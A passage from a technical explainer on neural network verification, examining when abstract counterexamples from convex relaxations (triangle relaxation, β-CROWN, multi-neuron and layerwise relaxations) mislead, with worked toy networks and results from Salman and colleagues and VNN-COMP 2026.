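Back-substitution usually gives an inequality because replacing an activation with a line can lower the margin. Here each activation is already on its line, so every replacement leaves the margin unchanged. The completed values therefore have a margin of exactly w·x + b for any starting input, and at the corner this equals the bound.

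If every pre-activation stays between its l and u, the completed values also satisfy the relaxation used in back-substitution, which bounds each unstable ReLU with one line below and one above. The lower line never rises above the upper one within that range, so a point on either line satisfies both inequalities, and the affine equations hold by construction. Under the same condition, the corner and its completed values minimise the margin over this relaxation.

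First-layer pre-activations always stay within their bounds, but later ones may not. For example, the extra neuron from the previous section has z₃ = h₁ + h₂ − 1 and bounds of −1 and 2. The lower bound relies on h₁ and h₂ being at least 0. If back-substitution from the margin uses lower lines of slope 1 at those two neurons, the completed values at x = (−1, 0) are h₁ = h₂ = −1, which gives z₃ = −3. The bound on the margin is still valid, but the completed values do not satisfy the relaxation. This can happen whenever a verifier computes l and u with different slopes from the ones it uses for the margin.

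Values that satisfy the two-line relaxation can still violate the triangle relaxation. Suppose the property is that Network A's output stays above −1, which is true because the output is never negative. The margin is y + 1, so back-substitution uses the lower lines. With slope 1, the bound is 2x₁ + 1, which falls to −1 at x₁ = −1. If x₂ = 0 there, both pre-activations are −1, and the lower line h = z makes both activations −1 too. The triangle relaxation excludes these values because it requires h ≥ 0. It proves the property with a margin of 1, as does back-substitution with slope 0. The values are therefore a counterexample for one choice of slopes, and the verifier could have removed them by tuning α.

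An upper line does not cause this problem because it is a side of the triangle. A lower line with slope 0 follows the triangle's edge only for negative z, and one with slope 1 only for positive z. With any slope in between, the line touches the triangle only at z = 0. If every unstable neuron that affects the bound uses its upper line, and the pre-activations stay within their bounds, the completed values satisfy the triangle relaxation, so the linear program cannot give a tighter bound. Network A meets these conditions for any property of the form "y stays below t", so the two methods gave the same bound earlier.

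### Is the corner a good substitute for the solver's answer?

Li, Song and Li compare three ways to obtain a candidate:

- **A linear-program solver** finds the exact minimum, but usually runs on a CPU, while the rest of the verifier processes thousands of subproblems at once on a GPU.
- **A gradient attack** is faster. If it fails, however, it returns an input that satisfies the property, which they say leaves the verifier without an abstract counterexample to work from.
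- **The corner formula** costs almost nothing because the verifier has already computed w. It always returns an input when the bound fails, and it runs in parallel on the GPU.

They choose the corner and call it a "high-quality proxy" for the best abstract counterexample. Their experiments measure how well the corner guides splitting but do not compare it with a solver's optimum.

Their objection to gradient attacks is too strong. The completed values at any input have a margin of w·x + b, so the input where a failed attack ends still gives an abstract counterexample to the two-line relaxation if w·x + b is zero or less there and the pre-activations stay within bounds. For Network A with a threshold of 2.5, this holds wherever x₁ is at least 0.5. An attack that maximises the real output ends at x₁ = 1, which is as good as the corner. However, attacks don't guarantee that their final input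 will meet this condition.

A short calculation shows when the corner must be close to the solver's answer. Let p be the linear program's minimum, x\* the input in any optimal solution and xᶜ the corner. Let g be the gap between p and the back-substitution bound, computed with the same l and u. The linear bound holds everywhere in the triangle relaxation, so w·x\* + b is at most p. Subtracting the bound's value at the corner from both sides gives:

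$$\sum_k |w_k|\,|x^*_k - x^c_k| \;\le\; g$$

For each input k with a nonzero coefficient wₖ, the corner is therefore within g/|wₖ| of the solver's answer, and the two agree on that input if the gap g is zero. The claim is sound when the gap is small compared with the coefficients. When a coefficient is zero or close to it, the inequality gives no useful bound for that input, and the corner may be far from the solver's answer.

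Network A shows this when its first input is fixed at 0. The pre-activations are then x₂ and −x₂, both bounded by −1 and 1, and the output is |x₂|. The table lists two false properties and the inputs that a solver and the corner formula would find. In both rows, back-substitution with equal slopes at the two neurons gives the same bound as the linear program and a coefficient of zero for x₂.

| Property | Inputs that really break it | Solver's optimal inputs | Corner | Real margin at the corner |
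|---|---|---|---|---|
| y stays below 0.8 | x₂ at least 0.8 from zero | any x₂ from −1 to 1 | x₂ = −1 | −0.2 |
| y stays above 0.3 | x₂ within 0.3 of zero | x₂ = 0 only | x₂ = −1 | 0.7 |

For the first property, the corner is a concrete counterexample. An interior-point solver could return a worse point, x₂ = 0, where the relaxation allows y to be 1 but the real output is 0, so the way a method breaks ties can change the verdict.

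In the second row, the solver's only optimal input is in the middle of the box. Its node values are all zero and match a real run, so it is a concrete counterexample. The corner formula can't return this input because it returns only corners. Changing the slopes switches its answer between −1 and 1, and the real margin at both is 0.7, the highest in the box. The formula therefore picks the worst candidate for a counterexample, even though its bound is as tight as the solver's.

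Whenever the gap is zero and the solver's optimum lies strictly between the two ends of an input's range, that input's coefficient must be zero. Optimising the slopes can therefore remove the information about where to look as the bound becomes tight. A verifier that stops after a few gradient steps will more often have small nonzero coefficients, but their signs may give little information about where the solver's optimum lies.

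### Corners outside the split

When a verifier splits on a neuron and fixes it as on, solutions to the linear program must satisfy z ≥ 0. β-CROWN, as Wang and colleagues derive it, replaces this constraint with a penalty term. The verifier subtracts βz from the bound, where β ≥ 0, and minimises the result over the original box. For a neuron fixed as off, it adds βz instead. The bound is valid for every such β, but the minimising corner may violate the split constraint.

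Take the property that Network A's output stays above −0.5, and consider the half where the first neuron is on. There h₁ = z₁, and with lower slope 0 at the second neuron, the bound is:

$$m \ge z_1 - \beta z_1 + 0.5 = (1-\beta)(x_1 + x_2) + 0.5$$

With β = 0.5, this falls to −0.5 at the corner (−1, −1). But z₁ is −2 there, so the corner belongs to the other half of the split. Raising β to 1 makes the bound 0.5 and proves the property for this half.

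A candidate on the wrong side is still an allowed input to the real network, so it is a concrete counterexample to the original problem if it breaks the property. The completed node values are less useful. At (−1, −1), they give h₁ = −2 and a margin of −1.5, which is below the bound of −0.5 by the penalty term. Li, Song and Li include the split constraints when they define a subproblem, but their corner formula uses only the box limits, so their candidates can fall outside the subproblem that produced them.

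A subproblem can contain no inputs. If x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1, the two neurons in Network A cannot both be off, because z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ is at least 1. A solver given both split constraints returns a Farkas certificate, which proves that the subproblem is infeasible. Bound propagation that ignores these constraints sets both activations to 0. For the true property that y stays above 0.9, it reports a margin of −0.9 and returns a corner as a candidate counterexample. With the same multiplier β on both neurons, the bound becomes −0.9 + 2βx₁, which is at least −0.9 + β. This bound is positive once β exceeds 0.9 and grows without limit as β increases. The multipliers then prove infeasibility, as a Farkas certificate does. Wang and colleagues note that optimising β can eliminate infeasible subproblems.

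### Integer variables and cutting planes

A mixed-integer solver works with the exact network. For each unstable ReLU, it adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l(1-a)$$

These constraints force h = z when a is 1 and h = 0 when a is 0. Every solution with whole-number values of a is therefore a real run of the network. If the margin of such a solution is zero or less, its input is a concrete counterexample, up to the solver's numerical tolerance. A solver that runs out of time may already have found a counterexample, and the verifier can then return "refuted" without waiting for the minimum. If it has not, its lower bound on the margin may still prove the property.

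If a can be any number between 0 and 1, the constraints describe the triangle again. Network A's abstract counterexample at (1, 0) has z = 1 and h = 1.5 at both neurons, which requires a = 0.75. A fractional value means that the solver has not fixed the neuron as on or off.

Mixed-integer solvers also use cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that every real run satisfies and some impossible assignments do not. Network A has a useful one:

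$$h_1 + h_2 \le x_1 + 1$$

The cut y ≤ x₁ + 1 holds because the real output is a convex function of the input, so the output minus x₁ + 1 reaches its maximum over the box at a corner, and it is 0 at all four corners. The triangle relaxation alone gives the weaker bound y ≤ x₁ + 2. Adding the cut lowers the largest possible y in the relaxation from 3 to 2, which proves the property for a threshold of 2.5 without any splits.

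Cuts can also lead to better candidates when the property is false. With a threshold of 1.8, the feasibility form could return x = (0, 0), where the real output is 0. The cut rules this out because, with it, y can reach 1.8 only if x₁ is at least 0.8, and the real output is at least 1.6 at every such input. If the verifier minimises the margin instead, every optimal solution has x₁ = 1 and h₁ + h₂ = 2. The constraints hᵢ ≥ zᵢ then force the activations to equal their pre-activations, so the solver's answer is a real run. More generally, a verifier can add a cut that excludes a spurious solution and solve again to get a new candidate without splitting the problem.

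GCP-CROWN brings cuts into bound propagation by giving each one a multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for splits. The verifier still ends up with a linear bound and can still take a corner, but filling in the other nodes becomes harder. In Network A, a multiplier of 1 on the cut cancels both activations from the bound:

$$m \ge 2.5 - (h_1 + h_2) + (h_1 + h_2 - x_1 - 1) = 1.5 - x_1$$

The calculation never replaces a ReLU with a line, so there is no line to place the activations on. The corner still gives a candidate input, but it no longer gives a natural set of node values.

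Some spurious solutions satisfy every valid cut. With x₁ fixed at 0, the assignment x₂ = 0, h = (0.5, 0.5) is the average of the real runs at x₂ = −1 and x₂ = 1. Any linear inequality that holds for both runs also holds for their average. If the property is y < 0.8, both runs violate it, but the real network satisfies it at x₂ = 0. Fixing either neuron as on or off eliminates the assignment. A simplex solver would not return it even without a split, because it returns a vertex, and the optimal vertices here are the two real runs.

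## When does an abstract counterexample mislead?

A candidate input can satisfy the property on the real network while another input breaks it. Network A cannot produce this case with the property that y stays below a threshold, but Network B can. It has one input x between −1 and 1, four ReLUs in a single layer and one output:

$$h_1 = h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$
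$$y = (h_1 + h_2) - \tfrac12 (h_3 + h_4)$$

In the real network, h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄ both equal |x|. The output y is therefore 0.5|x|, which is 0 in the middle of the interval and 0.5 at both ends. This means the property y < 0.6 holds throughout the interval, while y < 0.4 fails wherever |x| ≥ 0.8.

### One assignment for a true and a false property

All four pre-activations range from −1 to 1, so the top line of every triangle is h ≤ (z + 1)/2. To maximise y, the linear program puts h₁ and h₂ on their top lines and makes h₃ and h₄ as small as the triangles allow:

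$$h_1 + h_2 \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{-x+1}{2} = 1, \qquad h_3 + h_4 \ge |x|$$
$$y \le 1 - 0.5|x|$$

The largest value is 1, reached only by the assignment x = 0 with h = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Changing the threshold only shifts the margin by a constant, so the solver returns this assignment for both properties. The abstract margin is −0.4 for the true property and −0.6 for the false one. The real output at x = 0 is 0, which satisfies both properties, so the abstract counterexample is spurious in both cases. Neither the assignment nor the test of x = 0 on the real network distinguishes the true property from the false one.

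The assignment sets h₁ to 0.5 and h₃ to 0, but the two are equal in every real run because they are the same function of the same input. The triangle relaxation allows them to differ because it has no constraint that links them. Roth (2021), in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, traces this kind of error to treating the neurons of a layer individually, with a separate worst case for each. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give an even smaller example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). Its output is always 0, but on the same interval the triangle relaxation allows any value from −0.5 to 0.5.

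Back-substitution gives the same bound but a different candidate. With lower slopes α₃ and α₄ at the last two neurons and a threshold of t, it gives:

$$m \ge t - 1 + \tfrac12(\alpha_3 - \alpha_4)\,x$$

The bound is highest when the two slopes are equal, which makes the coefficient of x zero. The corner formula treats zero as positive, so it returns x = −1. The real output there is 0.5, so this point is a concrete counterexample to the false property. A verifier that uses the corner would return "refuted" for the threshold of 0.4 and "undecided" for 0.6.

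This is luck, because the formula can only return an endpoint of the interval, and Network B reaches its maximum at both endpoints.

### Four misreadings

An abstract counterexample can exist even when the property holds. This happens for Network B at every threshold above 0.5 and up to 1. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) states that, in general, a relaxation fails to prove a true property when the threshold lies between the network's true maximum and the relaxation's maximum.

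An abstract counterexample is some evidence that a property is false, because every false property has one and some true properties do not. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the relaxation fails to prove true properties. If it fails for 90% of them, an abstract counterexample multiplies the odds that the property is false by 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If it fails for 10%, the factor is 10. This rate varies widely between trained networks, so the same result can be much stronger evidence for one network than for another.

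The opposite mistake is to treat a spurious counterexample as evidence that the property holds. With a threshold of 0.4, Network B's candidate satisfies the property with a real margin of 0.4, the largest in the box, but a fifth of the inputs violate it.

Verification algorithms account for this in their stopping rules. When bounds are inconclusive, Gokavarapu's verifier makes some of the ReLUs exact, then either confirms a counterexample on the real network, proves that the subproblem contains none, or splits further. Ostrovsky and colleagues describe a loop that ends only with a proof or a true counterexample, verifying the original network if necessary. Yang and colleagues rule out a suspect region only once its linear constraints have no solution.

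Another mistake is to treat the size of the abstract violation as the severity of the real one. With a threshold of 0.4, Network B has an abstract violation of 0.6, but its worst real violation is 0.1. Abstract violations can also rank networks in the wrong order. Network A, with a threshold of 2.1, has a larger abstract violation than Network B, at 0.9, but its property is true.

Adding neurons to a network can easily increase the abstract violation without changing what the network computes. For example, if we add 100 × (ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)) to Network B's output using two new neurons, the triangle relaxation allows y to reach 51. For the true property with threshold 0.6, the abstract violation grows from 0.4 to 50.4. No real violation can exceed the largest abstract one, but a bound of 50.4 is not much use here.

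Finally, a reader might assume that the candidate marks the network's weak spot, the input where it comes closest to breaking the property. The linear program actually looks for the input where the real output plus the looseness of the relaxation is greatest. For Network B, the two parts are:

$$1 - 0.5|x| \;=\; \underbrace{0.5|x|}_{\text{real output}} + \underbrace{(1 - |x|)}_{\text{looseness}}$$

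| Distance of x from zero | Real output | Looseness | Largest output in the relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

As the input moves away from zero, the looseness of the relaxation shrinks twice as fast as the real output grows, so their sum is greatest at zero, where the relaxation is loosest. The solver maximizes this sum, so it never returns the ends of the interval, where the relaxation is exact and the real output is highest. A candidate is a good guide to where the real output is highest when the looseness is roughly constant over the box, or at least varies less than the real output does.

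### The single-neuron barrier

All four mistakes depend on the relaxation being loose, so a tighter one might prevent them. Better pre-activation bounds would not help Network B, because its bounds of −1 and 1 are already exact.

Salman and colleagues considered every relaxation that bounds each activation function separately, with a convex function below and a concave function above. For a ReLU, the tightest such relaxation is the triangle, so Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly and Wong and Kolter's method cannot give a better bound than the triangle's linear program with the tightest available l and u. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier, which for Network B is y ≤ 1.

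The barrier also applies to a method that starts from the exact network. Instead of relaxing the equation h = ReLU(z), Dvijotham and colleagues keep it, add a penalty for violating it, and search for the penalties that give the best bound. Salman and colleagues prove that this bound is the same as the triangle's. The penalty is a linear function of z and ReLU(z), and a linear function has the same minimum over a curve as over the curve's convex hull, which for a ReLU is the triangle. The proof assumes that no two activations in a layer share a pre-activation. This assumption also holds for sigmoid, tanh and max pooling over windows that do not overlap.

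In an appendix, Salman and colleagues list three sources of looseness:

- The relaxation covers a whole box of pre-activations, which can lose correlations between neurons in the same layer.
- The verifier computes l and u layer by layer, so loose bounds early on make later bounds looser.
- Every unstable ReLU adds some error of its own.

Network B has only one hidden layer and exact pre-activation bounds, so errors do not build up across layers. Its four pre-activations are always (x, −x, x, −x), so they lie on a line segment, but the relaxation allows every point in the four-dimensional box around that segment.

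Tjandraatmadja and colleagues get past the barrier while still treating one neuron at a time. They relax the ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, so their inequalities use the neuron's inputs instead of its pre-activation. In Network A, their formula gives these two inequalities, among others:

$$h_1 \le 1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 \le 1 - x_2$$

Adding these inequalities gives y ≤ 2, the true maximum, whereas the triangle relaxation gave 3. No convex relaxation of a single neuron is tighter than this one when the neuron's inputs range over a box. The relaxation can require exponentially many inequalities, but the paper includes an algorithm that finds the most violated one in time proportional to the number of inputs, so a verifier can add them as needed.

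The method does not help with Network B. Each of its neurons has a single input, so the weighted sum contains no information that the pre-activation lacks. The relaxation is therefore the triangle again, which still omits a fact about two neurons.

### Relaxing several neurons together

Multi-neuron relaxations add constraints that involve several ReLUs at once. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) introduced the approach with k-ReLU, which groups up to k unstable neurons from the same layer. As Roth explains it, the verifier first finds constraints that relate the pre-activations in a group, then works out what they imply for the activations.

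For Network B, z₁ − z₃ = 0 holds at every input. The two neurons are therefore on together or off together, and in both cases h₁ = h₃. The same reasoning gives h₂ = h₄. With these two equations, the output simplifies:

$$y = \tfrac12 (h_1 + h_2) \le \tfrac12$$

This is the true maximum. With the threshold at 0.6, the bound on the margin is now 0.1, which proves the property, which is true. With the threshold at 0.4, the bound is −0.1, which exactly matches the worst real violation.

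The result depends on which neurons are grouped together. Suppose the verifier groups h₁ with h₂ and h₃ with h₄. The tightest joint relaxation of the first pair is h₁ − h₂ = x and |x| ≤ h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, and the second pair has the same constraints. The earlier assignment, x = 0 and h = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), satisfies all of them, so the bound is still y ≤ 1. Grouping all four neurons would avoid the problem, but large groups require a lot of computation. The survey *SoK* (2020) describes multi-neuron relaxations as the tightest linear relaxations and the least scalable, since the tightest version can need exponentially many constraints.

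If a network has one hidden layer, a large enough group always gives exact bounds, a result that Mao and colleagues credit to Baader and colleagues. The output of such a network is a linear function of the input and the activations, so its maximum over the convex hull of all real runs equals its maximum over the runs themselves. An abstract counterexample therefore exists only if the property is false.

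The candidate counterexample can still be spurious because the relaxation also allows averages of real runs, as it did for Network A with x₁ fixed at 0. In Network B, one such average is x = 0 with all four activations at 0.5.

### Network C

With a second hidden layer, even the verdict can go wrong. Network C also has one input between −1 and 1:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$$
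$$y = h_1 - h_3$$

Subtracting ReLU(h₁ − h₂) from h₁ gives y = min(h₁, h₂). One of the two is always 0, so the real output is 0 at every input, and the property that y stays below 0.3 holds by a margin of 0.3.

A layerwise relaxation is one in which each constraint involves only a layer and the one directly before it. It may treat all the neurons of a layer jointly, at any cost. It still cannot prove this property if it is convex:

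1. At x = 1 the real activations (h₁, h₂) are (1, 0), and at x = −1 they are (0, 1). A sound relaxation has to allow both.
2. A convex relaxation that allows two points also allows their midpoint, which is x = 0 with (h₁, h₂) = (0.5, 0.5).
3. Given those activations, the rest of the real network computes h₃ = ReLU(0) = 0 and y = 0.5.
4. The constraints on the later layers do not involve x. They have to allow whatever the real network would compute from any pair (h₁, h₂) that the first layer's relaxation lets through, so they allow y = 0.5.

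The result is an abstract counterexample with a margin of −0.2. The ordinary triangle relaxation does no worse, because it gives h₁ ≤ (1 + x)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2, and the smaller of these bounds is at most 0.5. Relaxing each layer jointly therefore does not improve the result for this property.

The missing fact is almost the same as in Network B. In every real run h₁ − h₂ = x, so h₃ = ReLU(x) = h₁. The equation h₁ = h₃ would give y = 0. But the duplicates are now in different layers, and they are equal only because of how both depend on x, which no constraint on adjacent layers can express.

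### The incompleteness theorem

Mao and colleagues generalise this argument. Divide a network into an early part f₁ and a later part f₂, and let X be the set of allowed inputs. The early part can produce only the hidden states in f₁(X), but a convex layerwise relaxation has to allow at least their convex hull, written conv(f₁(X)). Constraints on later layers cannot shrink that set, so the relaxation's upper bound on the output satisfies:

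$$\text{upper bound} \;\ge\; \max_{u \,\in\, \mathrm{conv}(f_1(X))} f_2(u)$$

The bound is inexact whenever f₂ is larger at some point of the hull than at any state the network can reach. In Network C, the reachable states form an L along the two axes. Their hull is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and min(h₁, h₂) is 0.5 at the midpoint of its longest side.

Mao and colleagues prove that for every convex polytope of inputs with more than one point, and every number T, some ReLU network makes even the tightest layerwise relaxation overestimate the true maximum by at least T. They prove a matching result for the minimum. For inputs from −1 to 1, we can prove the claim about the maximum by multiplying Network C's output by 2T. The real output is still 0, but the relaxation allows T. Mao and colleagues use a different network in their proof, with real hidden states that move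 from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). Its output is lowest at (1, 0.5), halfway between the two ends but not on the path. They have also formalised their results in the proof assistant Lean.

Multiplying the output only changes the units, so Mao and colleagues also prove a version about relative error. The relaxation's range can be wider than the network's true output range by any factor. Network C is an extreme case because its true range is a single point.

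They also consider relaxations that cover several consecutive layers at once. One that covers both hidden layers of Network C would include h₁ = h₃ and give the exact answer. But ReLU layers inserted between the two would pass h₁ and h₂ along unchanged, because neither value is negative. With enough of these layers, no block that the relaxation covers contains both the input and h₃, and the bound returns to 0.5. The construction defeats a relaxation that covers any fixed number of layers, and even one that covers 99% of the network's depth, however deep the network is.

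### Assumptions and ways out

The theorem shows that a bad network exists for each relaxation of this kind, but trained networks may not resemble Network C, and the size of the error on a typical trained network has to be measured. The theorem also applies only to a relaxation that takes the network as written and the input set as a whole. Rewriting the network or splitting the input set can restore exact bounds.

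A relaxation that covers the full depth of the network is also exempt. The convex hull of all complete runs gives exact bounds, but as Tjandraatmadja and colleagues point out, computing it is no easier than the original verification problem. A verifier can instead use a looser version of the full-depth relaxation, which is how Mao and colleagues classify GCP-CROWN's cutting planes. The single cut h₁ ≤ h₃ would prove Network C's property, but finding the right cut in a large network is difficult. Mao and colleagues write that their results essentially rule out complete verifiers based solely on convex relaxation. That is a fair summary for practical relaxations, but their theorem exempts full-depth ones.

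Rewriting the network can also help. Network B computes the same function as ½(h₁ + h₂), and the triangle relaxation is exact on that version. For single-neuron relaxations, this works only for networks with one input. Mao and colleagues cite a proof by Baader and colleagues that the triangle relaxation cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs. One such network is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The triangle relaxation gives it an upper bound of 1.5. Adding the constraint ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which involves x₂ as well as the neuron's input, lowers the bound to the true maximum of 1.

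With joint relaxations, every ReLU network has an equivalent version that a layerwise relaxation bounds exactly. The proof appends a small network that clips the output to its true range, from its minimum p to its maximum q:

$$p + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - p) - \mathrm{ReLU}(y - q)$$

Clipping leaves every real output unchanged, and a joint relaxation of the two ReLUs keeps the result between p and q. But building the clipped network requires already knowing p and q, the numbers the verifier is meant to compute. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is impractical. It still shows that the obstacle comes from how a network is written, because the same function can always be written as a network without that obstacle.

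The practical way to avoid this relaxation error is to divide the input set, as branch and bound already does. The tightest layerwise relaxation becomes exact once every piece of the input set stays convex through every layer. For Network C, one cut at x = 0 is enough. The hidden states are (x, 0) on the right half and (0, −x) on the left, so each half gives a line segment and y = 0. Every ReLU is also stable on each half, so the ordinary triangle relaxation is exact as well.

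Joint relaxations can need far fewer pieces than single-neuron relaxations. For a network that computes the largest of d inputs, Mao and colleagues show that the tightest layerwise relaxation needs one piece, while branch and bound with single-neuron relaxations needs 2^(d−1). Their comparison assumes that the single-neuron method keeps splitting until every ReLU is stable, because only then are its bounds guaranteed to be exact. A verifier proving a property can stop splitting a piece as soon as its bound is positive, so it may need far fewer than 2^(d−1) pieces.

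## How often do abstract counterexamples mislead on trained networks?

The weights of Networks B and C were chosen to make a relaxation fail, so these networks don't show how often this happens in practice. To measure that, researchers test a large set of properties of trained networks. They use a relaxation to prove some of the properties, which therefore have no abstract counterexample, and an attack, such as a gradient search, to refute others by finding a concrete counterexample. The remaining properties have an abstract counterexample but no known concrete one. Only a complete verifier can determine which of these properties hold, and the abstract counterexample is misleading for those that do.

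The results give two rates. The first is the share of properties the relaxation fails to prove that are actually true, which depends heavily on how many false properties are in the set. The second is the share of true properties that the relaxation fails to prove, which determines how strongly an abstract counterexample suggests a violation.

### Four methods on the same images

Salman and colleagues made this comparison in 2019 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Each property says that the network labels an image correctly and that no change of up to ε per pixel alters the label, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They ran four methods on the test images:

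- projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack
- a mixed-integer solver, which is exact but had an hour per problem
- the triangle relaxation's linear program, with the tightest l and u
- Wong and Kolter's single backward pass, which gives a weaker bound from the dual

They also trained the networks in three ways. Ordinary training uses the original images, adversarial training uses the altered images that PGD finds, and certified training uses Wong and Kolter's bound. The table shows some of the results for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, as percentages of the test images. The last column is the difference between the previous two columns.

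| Training and ε | Already misclassified | Violation found by exact solver | Not proved by exact solver | Not proved by triangle relaxation | Safe but not proved by relaxation (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.02 | 2.05 | 10.16 | 13.48 | 26.41 | 12.93 |
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 2.05 | 20.43 | 48.67 | 65.70 | 17.03 |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 3.33 | 16.25 | 34.37 | 61.59 | 27.22 |
| Certified, 0.1 | 4.09 | 14.45 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 2.79 |
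| Certified, 0.3 | 39.22 | 59.85 | 59.85 | 60.17 | 0.32 |

In the adversarial row, 58.26% of the test images are ones that the network classifies correctly but the relaxation cannot prove robust. At least 47% of these are safe, and the share could be higher because the exact solver ran out of time on another 18.12% of the test set. The solver settled every image for the networks with certified training, so their figures are exact. At ε = 0.1, only 21% of the correctly classified images that the relaxation cannot prove robust are safe.

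The two training methods differ more in how much an abstract counterexample raises the odds of a violation. With adversarial training, the relaxation fails to prove between 41% and 54% of the true properties, assuming that the exact solver also settled everything the relaxation proved, so an abstract counterexample only about doubles the odds. With certified training at the same ε, the relaxation fails to prove 3.3% of them, so an abstract counterexample raises the odds by a factor of about 30.

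PGD also missed violations. For the certified network at ε = 0.3, it found violations for 57.29% of the images, and the relaxation gave abstract counterexamples for another 2.88%. This second group consists of 0.32% of all images that are safe and 2.56%, almost nine-tenths of the group, for which the abstract counterexample correctly indicated a violation that PGD had missed. At ε = 0.1, nearly three-quarters of the corresponding group is safe. A failed attack is therefore not enough to dismiss an abstract counterexample, especially when the relaxation is tight.

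For the adversarial network, Wong and Kolter's backward pass left 71.34% of the images unproved, and the exact solver left 34.37%. Solving the linear program exactly left 61.59% unproved, closing only about a quarter of that gap. Salman and colleagues concluded that the convex relaxation barrier is a problem in practice as well as in theory.

One of their networks has a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, so its pre-activation bounds are exact. After adversarial training at ε = 0.1, the relaxation still left 60.14% of the images unproved, compared with 30.81% for the exact solver. The whole difference comes from relaxing the neurons separately, as in Network B.

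A second experiment included CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For ten images from each dataset, Salman and colleagues compared the largest ε that a relaxation could prove safe with the smallest ε at which PGD found a violation. On MNIST, PGD's value was 1.5 to 5 times the relaxation's for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times for those with certified training. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times for all the networks. At any ε between the two values, an abstract counterexample exists but PGD finds no violation. Ten images per dataset is a small sample, however, and the experiment used no exact solver, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the attack.

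### The band in 2026

Complete verifiers can now settle much of the band. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN correctly settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or about 94%. Comparing it with SuperSimple, the entry that never splits, gives a rough estimate of how many of these needed branching. Both tools use the same bound-propagation library, but the estimate is rough partly because SuperSimple's bounds can be looser than the triangle relaxation's.

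The table is based on results reported by Ladner and colleagues. It assumes that α,β-CROWN also settled every problem that SuperSimple did.

| Problem set | Left open by SuperSimple | Then proved by α,β-CROWN | Then refuted by α,β-CROWN | Still unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 257 of 1,080 | 257 | 0 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 94 of 186 | 85 | 9 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 167 of 200 | 127 | 0 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 165 of 200 | 139 | 3 | 23 |
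| Challenging Certified Training | 49 of 60 | 27 | 0 | 22 |
| SoundnessBench | 49 of 60 | 3 | 45 | 1 |

The safeNLP networks classify sentences, for example to detect when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. SuperSimple's attack found all 662 violations in this set, and the other 418 properties are true. SuperSimple's bounds failed to prove 257 of those 418, or 61%, so a failed bound alone multiplies the odds of a violation by only about 1.6. These networks have one hidden layer, so the pre-activation bounds are exact. If α-CROWN's slopes converged to their best values, its bounds match the linear program's, and all 257 properties have abstract counterexamples in the triangle relaxation.

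SoundnessBench, which contains hidden violations, gives almost the opposite result. SuperSimple's attack found none of the violations, and at least 45 of the 49 properties that SuperSimple left open were false. The share of misleading abstract counterexamples among the open properties therefore depends on how well the attack works on that kind of problem, as well as on how loose the relaxation is.

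The other sets aren't random samples either. The CIFAR-100 set excludes images that CROWN could already prove robust, and includes only a small proportion with known violations. A set of 200 problems on vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, was filtered more strictly. It excludes any problem that a CROWN-like method could easily prove or that PGD could refute with 1,000 restarts, so nearly all the remaining problems are in the band. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of these properties and refuted none.

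The other 77 are less certain. The tool ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, and the organisers accepted this because no other tool produced a counterexample. But the organisers counted ten of ACT's answers elsewhere as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, so its result is weak evidence for the properties that no other tool could prove.

### Training against abstract counterexamples

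Certified training makes abstract counterexamples more reliable because it changes the network to suit the relaxation. Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the right label scores poorly. The usual loss, cross-entropy, can be written in terms of the margins mᵢ between the right label and each rival:

$$\text{loss} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_i e^{-m_i}\Big)$$

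The loss falls as any margin rises, so replacing each margin with its lower bound over the input box gives a value at least as large as the worst real loss in the box. Wong and Kolter's method trains the network to minimise this value, called the verified loss. This training works against abstract counterexamples because it adjusts the weights to raise a failing bound whether or not a real input breaks the property.

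There are two ways to raise the bound. Training can make the network's real outputs safer, or it can change the weights so that the relaxation is less loose. To see both in Network B, let a and b be its output weights:

$$y = a\,(h_1 + h_2) - b\,(h_3 + h_4)$$

Originally, a is 1 and b is 0.5. The real output is (a − b)|x|, but the largest output in the triangle relaxation is a, at x = 0. For the true property y < 0.6, the bound on the margin is therefore 0.6 − a, which doesn't depend on b. Training that minimises only the verified loss lowers a and leaves b unchanged. At a = 0.55 the relaxation proves the property, but training has cut the real output by nine-tenths, from 0.5|x| to 0.05|x|, to rule out a value of 1 that no input produces.

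A second loss term that rewards the original outputs can avoid this. It favours a = 0.5 and b = 0, which gives the rewritten version of Network B on which the triangle relaxation is exact. Large networks rarely have such an easy solution, so certified training usually has to balance the two terms.

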